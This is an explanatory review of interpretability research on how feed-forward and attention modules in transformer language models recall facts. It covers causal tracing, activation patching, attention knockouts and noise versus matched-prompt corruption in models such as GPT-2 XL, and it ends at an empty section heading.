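# Factual recall and context in transformer components, and the causal interventions that separate them

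## What each transformer layer adds, and how swapping activations tests it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. When it answers a question, it can draw on parametric memory, which is the facts stored in its weights (the numbers learned in training), and on contextual information, which comes from the text it is given, such as a pasted article or an earlier sentence. In a common account, the feed-forward networks hold the memory and attention handles the context. Since 2022, researchers have tested this account by damaging a model's input, then putting back single pieces of the undamaged computation to see which ones restore the answer.

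### The residual stream

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that features in much of the early work, has 48 of them. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward network (FFN), which many papers call the MLP. Neither module replaces the vector. Each one computes something and adds it on, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write as

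h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its FFN. Each module adds its output to a running vector, usually called the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's original vector plus the output of every module so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view in detail. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, then turns the logits into probabilities.

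Only attention moves information between positions. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, takes a weighted sum of what those positions hold, and writes the result into the current position. The FFN transforms each position's vector separately, with the same weights everywhere. Elhage and colleagues explain that a model with no layers can predict only from the current token, so the best it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with FFNs but no attention would have the same limitation. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it could use only "downtown" to predict the next token.

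In GPT-2, the FFN comes after attention, so its input, h(l−1) + a(l), includes what attention has just retrieved in the same layer. Some other models, such as GPT-J, run the two modules in parallel on h(l−1), but the FFN still receives what attention retrieved in all the earlier layers.

### Where the memory and routing hypothesis comes from

The memory half goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They noticed that an FFN has nearly the same form as a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

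FFN(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key. The closer x matches a key, the larger the coefficient for that key, and the output is the sum of the corresponding rows of V, the values, each multiplied by its coefficient. In their illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value favours the word "while" as the next token.

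To see whether real keys behave like this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and had graduate students inspect the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in the lower layers, such as a shared last word, and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The evidence on the values is weaker. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top-ranked token almost never matched the word that came next in its key's strongest trigger. In the upper layers the match rate rose to about 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. These results also concern patterns in text, and detecting that a passage is about television shows is quite different from storing a fact such as who founded a company.

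Elhage and colleagues supplied the routing half of the hypothesis. They described moving information as an attention head's basic function and showed that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. But they studied very small models, with at most two layers and no FFNs, and wrote that they had had much less success in understanding FFNs. The two halves of the hypothesis therefore come from different models, and neither study compared the two modules on the same task. Meng and colleagues combined the halves to explain how models recall facts. They proposed that FFNs in the middle layers recall properties of a subject while the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. By 2026 the division had become a starting assumption. In *DUD*, Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) adopt it from this earlier work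 and score attention and FFNs separately to predict wrong answers.

The architecture does not force this division of labour. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied an artificial task in which a prompt hides a subject and a relation (a country and "capital", say) among meaningless tokens, and the model must give the right answer. They proved that a single-layer transformer can answer every such prompt correctly if the number of either its attention parameters or its FFN parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. When attention stores the facts, they are in the matrices that determine what a head copies. The proof covers what one layer can do and does not establish what training produces in a large model. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, point out that both modules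 score a set of keys and add up the matching values. Attention gets its keys and values from the tokens in the prompt, while the FFN's are fixed weights. But an FFN also works on whatever attention has already brought in, so it can in principle process context, just as attention can store facts. Whether trained models divide the work as hypothesised is therefore an empirical question.

### Three runs of the same model

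An activation is any vector that a model computes on the way to an answer. Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with the value it had in another. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, an experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on the same sentence about Germany, but overwrites one activation with the saved value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried something that matters for the answer.

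Meng and colleagues used a version with one prompt and three runs.

- In the clean run, the model gets the normal prompt, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves all the activations.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The model loses information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. Other researchers swap in a matched second prompt instead of adding noise, and this choice affects the results.
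- In the patched run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run with the same noise but puts one or more clean activations back. Everything downstream of the patch then computes as usual.

Three measures follow from the probability of the correct answer in each run.

Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted)

Restoration score = indirect effect ÷ total effect

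A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the answer's original probability. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this ratio for FFNs, and Bu and colleagues use it for both modules, averaging over the tokens of a sequence.

Suppose the clean run gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and the corrupted run gives it 0.10. The total effect is 0.50. With invented numbers for two patches at the same layer:

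| Run | Probability of the answer | Indirect effect | Restoration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | – | – |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | – | – |
| FFN output restored | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attention output restored | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

Restoring the FFN recovers half of the loss. Restoring attention makes the answer slightly less likely than when everything is corrupted, so its score is negative.

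The ratio can mislead in two ways. First, it divides by the total effect, so if the noise barely hurts the model (say, from 0.60 to 0.58), a change of just 0.01 gives a score of 0.5. Meng and colleagues found that weak noise left too small a gap to make out the effect of individual components. Second, probabilities do not grow evenly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because components add to logits more or less directly.

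### Why the scores need not add up to 1

The two scores in the example sum to 0.4, and scores need not sum to 1 even when every module in the model is included. If the patch restores attention at layer 10 in a model like GPT-2, that layer's FFN receives a clean attention output added to a corrupted residual stream. Its output changes, and so do the outputs of the modules in all later layers. The score for attention at layer 10 includes the effect of the restored vector and of the changes it causes in later modules. The FFN's score also includes downstream changes, but these start at layer 11. Two scores can therefore count the same downstream computation twice, or two modules restored together can have an effect that neither has alone.

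Mixing clean and corrupted parts also puts the model in a state that would rarely occur in normal use. Bu and colleagues found that restoring a single module mostly gave negative scores, which they attributed to the mismatch between the clean module and the corrupted stream around it. The 0.5 in the table is higher than most of their scores.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact account of what is missing from the sum. It takes one more run: the clean prompt, with a single module set to its corrupted output. Suppose that doing this to the FFN in the example lowers the answer from 0.60 to 0.50. Restoring the FFN alone was worth 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Restoring everything except the FFN is worth 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Together that makes 0.65, but the total effect is only 0.50. The difference of −0.15 is the interaction, the part of the effect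 that belongs to neither side alone:

Interaction = P(clean) − P(module restored) − P(module corrupted) + P(corrupted) = 0.60 − 0.35 − 0.50 + 0.10 = −0.15

The interaction is zero if everything downstream responds linearly to the module and to the rest of the residual stream. The downstream response in a real transformer is generally nonlinear, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can grow with the size of the change in the module, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the downstream computation.

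Swapping activations can also give odd results. One test used GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, on sentences such as "Anna and Paul went home. Paul gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Replacing the outputs of those 26 heads with corrupted ones reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name by 4.75 points, but replacing the outputs of all 144 reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads favour the right name while the circuit is intact, but favour the wrong one when the circuit is corrupted.

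In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would hold up if another component changed. Testing that requires patching both. They did this for two heads in the same circuit, one of which feeds the other. When they fixed the later head's output and changed the earlier head, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The single measurement therefore carries over quite well for that pair, but a table of single-module scores cannot distinguish such a pair from one whose effects depend strongly on each other.

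### Restoring and removing

Restoring a component's clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that component is enough to recover the answer, while removing it from a clean run, often called a knockout, tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. In the first, component C produces the answer only if both A and B work. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so an experimenter who only restores components would miss A, even though removing A from a clean run breaks the answer. In the second, C needs only one of A and B. Restoring A alone recovers the answer, but removing it from a clean run has no effect because B still works, so an experimenter who only removes components would miss A.

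Real models contain cases close to the second circuit. For one head in GPT-2 small that copies the right name to the output, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranks first of all 144 heads when scored by restoring and twelfth when scored by corrupting. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, for a simplified model, that whether patching a component suffices and whether removing it hurts depend on largely unrelated quantities, and that redundancy alone can make the two tests disagree. If several components each carry enough signal to flip the answer, each is sufficient and none is necessary. Researchers most often go wrong when they infer from "this part suffices" that "this part is the mechanism". *Causality is Key for Interpretability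 Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that patching identifies one way to control a behaviour without showing that it is necessary or the only one.

Sufficiency tests can also hide the contribution of earlier attention, which matters for the memory and routing hypothesis. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an FFN neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output fully recovers the answer, but restoring only the head's output does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoration scores would therefore attribute the answer entirely to the FFN, even though the neuron depends on the head. A clean FFN output includes the effects of all the clean attention before it, so a high FFN score is compatible with a substantial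 contribution from attention in earlier layers.

### Storage, use and confidence

When papers in this field speak of "locating" knowledge, they can mean finding which weights hold a fact, which activations carry it while the model answers a given prompt, or where the network contains information about how likely the answer is to be right. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activation patching directly measures only which activations carry the fact.

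Hase and colleagues found that restoration scores are a poor guide to where a fact is stored, at least if successful editing is the test. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, measured restoration scores for its FFNs layer by layer, and then tried to overwrite each fact by changing the FFN weights at a chosen layer, using an editing method from Meng and colleagues. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the restoration score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default layer for such edits, facts with higher scores were if anything slightly harder to overwrite. These findings do not refute the tracing results, because an edit may override a fact from a layer that never held it. For the same reason, a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

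*SCIURus* (Teplica et al., 2025) reports strong evidence from eight models that confidence arises in the same parts of the network as the factual content. In principle, it could instead arise in other components that contribute little to choosing the answer.

### Measuring uncertainty by wrong answers

Researchers usually look for information about confidence by training a probe, a small classifier that uses measurements from inside the model to predict some property, in this case whether the answer is wrong. The measurements can be raw activations, but Bu and colleagues use the restoration scores themselves, two for each layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody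 would conclude that the pond represents the word.

The standard metric for such a predictor is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one. Three wrong and four correct answers form twelve pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. If the wrong answer gets the higher uncertainty in nine of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

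AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Halving every confidence value would leave the AUROC unchanged but could make the calibration much worse.

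Most of the studies here judge an uncertainty score by how well it predicts wrong answers. Bu and colleagues even label an answer "uncertain" whenever its wording overlaps too little with the reference answer. This is practical because answers are easy to check against a reference, but it treats error and uncertainty as the same thing. A model that learned a false fact from thousands of web pages may repeat it with high confidence every time. This kind of evaluation penalizes a score that reports low uncertainty for that answer, even if the score accurately describes the model's state.

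## How GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Most later work on the memory and routing hypothesis starts from an experiment that Meng and colleagues ran on GPT-2 XL in 2022. They used a three-run procedure they called causal tracing to study where in the network and at which word of the prompt a fact becomes available.

### A thousand facts, corrupted and restored

To collect prompts, they had the model continue statements from CounterFact, their own dataset of simple facts about people, places and products. They kept the cases in which the model named the right answer before any other capitalised word, cut the text off just before that answer, and drew 1,000 of the resulting prompts at random. The right answer was therefore the model's most likely next word, but its probability averaged only 27.0%.

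They then added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, to the vectors of the subject's tokens. They repeated every run with ten different draws of noise. The probability of the right answer fell to 8.47%, which they report as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

Next they restored one hidden state at a time, meaning the whole residual stream at one token after one layer, for every token and layer. Restoring a state in the last layers at the prompt's last token brought the answer back, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. They also found an effect they had not expected, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Their appendix gives a lower figure for the same layer, an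 average probability of 15.0%, which would be a gain of about 6.5 points. By either figure, restoring one state at the end of the name reverses much of the effect of corrupting the whole name.

### FFNs at the subject, attention at the end

A hidden state contains the output of every module before it, so restoring one does not separate the effect of FFN modules from that of attention modules. Restoring the output of a single FFN or attention module had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information builds up over many layers, and from then on they restored either the FFN or the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers at one token.

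| What they restored | Token | Points recovered | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole hidden state (layer 15) | Last of the subject | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| Ten FFN outputs (around layer 17) | Last of the subject | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Ten attention outputs (around layer 32) | Last of the prompt | 8.0 | 0.43 |

At the end of the subject's name, the FFNs recovered four times as much of the answer's probability as attention did. But across all positions, the best attention window raised that probability to 16.5%, against 15.0% for the best FFN window. The importance of each module therefore depends on position. FFNs matter in the middle layers while the model processes the end of the subject, and attention matters later, at the token where the model predicts the next word. The experiment does not show that FFNs matter more than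 attention for recalling facts, and the popular summary that facts are in the FFNs leaves out both the position and the role of attention.

These averages also understate how much a window can recover for a single fact, because the best window varies from fact to fact. With the best FFN window chosen for each fact, the answer's probability recovered to 23.6% on average, close to the clean run's 27.0%. With the best attention window, it recovered to 19.4%. Choosing the best of many windows inflates both numbers somewhat.

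Each window spans ten layers, about a fifth of the network, so a high score could come mostly from one FFN in the window or from several together.

### Severing the FFNs

Meng and colleagues also tested which path the recovery takes. Suppose the experimenter restores the clean state at the subject's last token after layer 5. In an ordinary patched run, the FFNs above layer 5 then respond to a cleaner input at that token. In the severed run, the experimenter holds those FFNs at their outputs from the corrupted run, so any recovery must come through routes that bypass them.

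With the FFNs severed, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect on the answer, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention at the same token instead produced no such transition.

Restoration had shown only that clean FFN outputs are enough to recover part of the answer. The severing test also shows that an early clean state does not help without the later FFNs. FFNs somewhere in the middle layers seem to turn a vector that identifies the subject into one from which the rest of the network can get the answer. After that point, FFNs contribute little more at this token.

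The test has two limits. It severs attention only at the subject's token and leaves intact the attention at the end of the prompt, which has to fetch the result, so it is no evidence that recall could work without attention. A severed FFN also keeps adding the output it computed for the garbled subject, and some of the lost recovery may come from that interference rather than from a missing fact.

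### Other models and untypical facts

The same prompts gave similar maps in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. FFNs again had large effects at the end of the subject, and attention dominated at the end of the prompt. But attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect at the subject's last token than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower model may have to gather the words of a name within a layer or two. The second explanation suits GPT-J better than GPT-NeoX, which has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that effects are concentrated in early attention in Qwen-based models too.

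Even within GPT-2 XL, individual facts can depart from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive FFN window was at "Windows", not at the last word. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was at "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame", which suggests that it predicted France from the French title. In another trace, of a low-confidence prediction, no FFN window in the subject's name was decisive. The model seemed to use the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that the person played the piano.

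### Blocking attention between positions

Meng and colleagues proposed that attention merely copies what the FFNs have recalled. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined that step with a knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They left the prompt undamaged and stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. The model turns attention scores into weights that sum to one, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, and the last token receives nothing directly from the blocked tokens at that layer.

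Information can still pass through neighbouring layers, so they blocked nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They used CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. This test shows when information has to travel, whereas causal tracing shows which clean state can restore an answer.

Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation (such as "is owned by"), cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. So information about the relation reaches the last token before the critical information about the subject does.

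Almost all of the subject's contribution came from the last token of its name. Blocking the prompt's last token from attending to that token typically reduced the probability of the prediction by 50–100%, while blocking attention to the rest of the name usually left the prediction intact. This result agrees well with causal tracing, and it is stronger evidence because the intervention uses no noise.

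The 60% figure is partly an artefact, because models of this kind depend heavily on attention to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and the subject often comes first. When attention to the first token was left unblocked, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%, but the two peaks remained. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar late flow from the subject to the answer in Mamba models, which replace standard attention with a state that they update at each token.

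### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues inferred three steps from these and further experiments. FFNs add many associations to the vector at the subject's last token, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention there extracts the one attribute that matches the relation.

To study enrichment, they decoded the subject's vector into words partway through the network using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the vector as if it came from the last layer. At layer 40, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share reached nearly 50% in the intermediate and upper layers. It was about 4% for the average of the subject's raw token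 embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

They then set the outputs of ten consecutive modules at this token to zero. Removing early FFNs reduced the share of related words at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. This is probably the clearest evidence for the memory half of the hypothesis, and it comes from removing activations, whereas Meng and colleagues mostly restored them. It also suggests a larger role for the early layers than their tracing did, since their best FFN window ran from layer 13 to layer 22. However, the experiment measures associations in general, and a vector that encodes many words related to Iron Man may not contain the particular fact that a prompt asks for.

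When a prompt names the subject first, the model processes the subject before it has seen the relation, and no later token can change the subject's vector. That vector can therefore hardly be selective for the attribute the prompt asks about, so something at the end of the prompt has to pick it out. Geva and colleagues decoded the output of each module at the last token and recorded an "extraction" whenever its top word was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention made at least one extraction for 68.2% of the prompts and FFNs for 31.3%. In GPT-J the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced GPT-2 XL's attention figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the relation reduced it to 31.5%. Feeding attention an unenriched subject vector from an early layer also reduced extraction by up to half.

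Attention does more than copy the answer at this step. The answers it extracted ranked about 1,000th on average among the words decoded from the subject's vector, and attention moved them to first place. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still summarizes the tracing results as early retrieval in the FFNs followed by late transport in attention. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses the FFN phase as the basis of a method for generating more factual text. The method removes one span of FFN layers after another, finds the span that contributes most to factual answers, and uses that span's contribution to judge candidate tokens during generation. In the paper's own comparison, FFNs separated factual words from function words better than attention did.

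### Facts in the weights of attention heads

Geva and colleagues also found evidence that attention heads store some associations themselves. They multiplied each head's weights with the token embeddings to get a table, independent of any prompt, of the words the head promotes when it attends to each word in the vocabulary. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among some head's top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these mappings involved 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their tables contain hundreds of pairs, such as "Chicago" and "Illinois".

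This contradicts a strict division in which only FFNs hold memory. But many of the published examples are less specific than facts about a particular subject. One head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "oglu" to "Turkish". For the subject Philippus van Limborch, a head gets "Amsterdam" from the token "van", and it would presumably do the same for many other people with Dutch names. The method also finds no matching entry in any head for some 60–70% of extractions. It is only an approximation because it uses the raw embedding, while real heads read the enriched vector. In the unmatched cases, the head may well depend on what the FFNs wrote earlier.

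### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

A correct answer is weak evidence of recall if a name alone can suggest it. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly. They judged that the model probably uses shortcuts for 510 of them, such as guessing from a Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

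They then built separate datasets for four kinds of prediction. For exact recall, the prediction had to be correct, stable across paraphrases of the prompt, free of detectable shortcuts, and about a subject popular enough on Wikipedia. For shortcuts, they used confident predictions about made-up subjects, which the model cannot have memorised. Guesses were predictions of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that did not hold up across paraphrases. The fourth kind was the continuation of ordinary, non-factual text. On each they repeated both causal tracing and the attention knockout, with these results for GPT-2 XL:

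| Kind of prediction | Middle-layer FFNs at the subject's last token | Largest drop from blocking the subject | Largest drop from blocking the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Clear peak | 80% | 15–45% |
| Shortcut | No decisive position | Little or none | 20% |
| Guess | No clear peak | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | No peak | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall clearly showed the pattern that Meng and colleagues described, and it did so more sharply than the original data. For guesses and ordinary text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. Saynova and colleagues also traced two Llama 2 models and reached the same conclusions. When they mixed recall, shortcuts and guesses in about equal parts, the average again looked like the original result, even though two thirds of the prompts did not show the pattern by themselves. They do not claim that the 2022 result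 arose this way, but the mixture shows that an average over correct answers can reflect a pattern present in only a minority of them.

The differences are large enough that a small neural network, given only the tracing effects at three tokens, identified the kind of prediction with an accuracy of 0.72 for GPT-2 XL, where chance would give 0.25. Its accuracy was 0.78 and 0.74 for the two Llama 2 models. The four datasets contain different sorts of text, which may have helped the network. Saynova and colleagues also found that the results within a category changed with the probability of the prediction, so part of the apparent difference between recall and guessing may be a difference in confidence.

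### How heads and FFNs combine at the answer position

The modules at the last token of the prompt have to combine the subject and relation. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) argues that they do this largely by addition. The paper mainly studies Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small set of handwritten prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the residual stream is a sum, Chughtai et al. could convert each module's output at the last token into its direct contribution to the logit of every word. They also split each head's contribution by the token it attended to.

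Some heads attend to the subject and promote things associated with it, whether or not they answer the prompt. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject. A third group does both. Like the relation heads, the FFNs at this position promote many countries without favouring the right one.

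Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads and FFNs add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ends up with 4 and the others with 2, so the sum favors "Italy" even though no single group would have. This may also explain why late FFNs mattered so much for guesses in the experiments of Saynova and colleagues. An FFN that promotes every country equally helps most when the subject gives the model little information.

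Theoretical work confirms that a network can recall facts in this way. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single layer of attention without an FFN can return the right attribute, with one head for the subject and one for the relation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a network that retrieves all the subject's attributes together. Each further layer then uses two attention heads to discard half of the remaining attributes, so selecting among eight possible relations takes three of these layers. An FFN can also make this selection. Both results show what weights could do, but training may find a different solution.

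The roles of components in recall may not become fixed during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the components of OLMo-7B across 40 training snapshots. Attention heads changed roles more often than FFNs, and heads that served only particular facts changed the most. The set of fact-specific heads in the last intermediate snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the finished model (1 would mean identical sets). But that snapshot was taken less than a third of the way through training, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

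Other studies assign the late FFNs a more specific role than Chughtai and colleagues do. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how the 12-layer GPT-2 small completes prompts about the capitals of 15 countries. Two heads carry the country's name to the last token, and the FFN after the more important one appears to amplify that head's output while damping most of the others. From just before the FFN in layer 10 (counting from 0) to just after it, the decoded probability of the country fell from 54% to 29%, while that of its capital rose from 28% to 32%. This FFN therefore seems to convert the country into its capital. Attention also does some of this conversion, since one of the two heads already produces capitals when its only input is a country's embedding.

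When Lv and colleagues decoded the output of the layer-10 FFN by itself, both the country and the capital came out at 0%. The FFN changed the answer by shifting the balance between these two words, which were already in the stream. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction only if a module's output decoded to the answer, so their count would miss an FFN like this one. The 31.3% they report for FFNs may therefore be too low.

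Lv and colleagues also found that the last layer reduces the model's confidence in its answer. Its attention heads mix in frequent words such as "and", and its FFN pushes the residual stream towards an average word. When they counteracted both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. An answer with a low final probability may therefore have been much stronger a layer or two earlier.

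In multilingual models, which modules extract the answer varies with the architecture. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that attention does most of the extraction in mT5, much as in GPT-2, while both attention and FFNs extract answers in XGLM and EuroLLM. To check whether the FFNs were only passing on what attention had already extracted, the study counted the cases in which an FFN extracted the answer before any attention module did.

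*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) gives the strongest evidence for the role of late FFNs. Yan and Jia asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed the cases in which all three answers were right. In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the logit of the subject at the last token, while the FFNs raised the logits of all three answers much more than attention did. When the researchers blocked attention from the last token to the subject, the FFNs promoted the answers less, so the FFNs were not just raising the logits of cities or songs in general. From about layer 28, attention suppressed the answers already given, and the FFNs strengthened the suppression. Attention here uses the context to avoid repetition, which fits the routing half of the hypothesis,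 but the FFNs also help.

These findings do not fully agree with those of Chughtai and colleagues, who found that late FFNs barely responded to the subject. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, and none repeated the others' tests on its own model. Yan and Jia also point to a difficulty for all of this work, which is that an FFN that raises the logit of "Paris" may be recalling the fact from its own weights or amplifying a "Paris" that an earlier module added to the residual stream. Recall and amplification can alternate from layer to layer, and the measurements so far do not reliably distinguish them.

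## Repeating the test with matched prompts instead of noise

The tracing results for GPT-2 XL depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Besides their standard noise, Meng and colleagues tried other kinds, including one matched to the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and found that these also hurt the model enough to trace facts. Instead of adding noise, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", so that the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

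### 145 pairs of facts

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts from the data of Meng and colleagues. The prompts in a pair are about the same kind of fact and have the same number of tokens but different answers. In one pair, the answers are the sports played by Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL recalls these facts more confidently than those in the original experiment, giving the right answers an average probability of 49.0% compared with 27.0%. Zhang and Nanda also ran the noise version on the same prompts, so a difference in the facts cannot explain a difference in the results.

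Both versions of the test restored the outputs of five neighbouring FFNs at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With matched prompts, this peak did not stand out in either probabilities or logits. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with matched prompts. GPT-2 large, a smaller model, also showed a more pronounced peak with noise.

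Zhang and Nanda found a task where the swap gave the sharper peak, and they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. They had GPT-J do simple arithmetic after two worked examples, corrupted the two numbers in the last problem, and restored one FFN at a time at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, swapping in other random numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Noise results therefore can't be corrected simply by scaling them down.

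### What a swap leaves in place

A patch can only restore information that the corruption removed. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so the model still has this information after one is swapped for the other, and patching an FFN shows only its effect on what distinguishes the two. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country someone leads. Patching then finds components that respond to the particular leader, but misses those that establish that the answer is a country.

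Noise removes both general and specific information about the subject, so an FFN that adds only "famous European landmark" to the residual stream could make "Paris" more likely without containing the specific fact. Geva and colleagues found that FFNs at this token add many general associations. These may explain part of the higher peak, but nobody has measured how much.

A swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deleting information from "spoofing", or inserting misleading information. Swaps mainly make the model treat the prompt as a different prompt, while noise risks creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. After a swap, the restored FFN outputs for the Eiffel Tower compete with other activations that still point to Rome, which could also lower the peak.

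Researchers can't avoid the risk by using only a little noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than in the original experiment, the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

### Attention heads under noise

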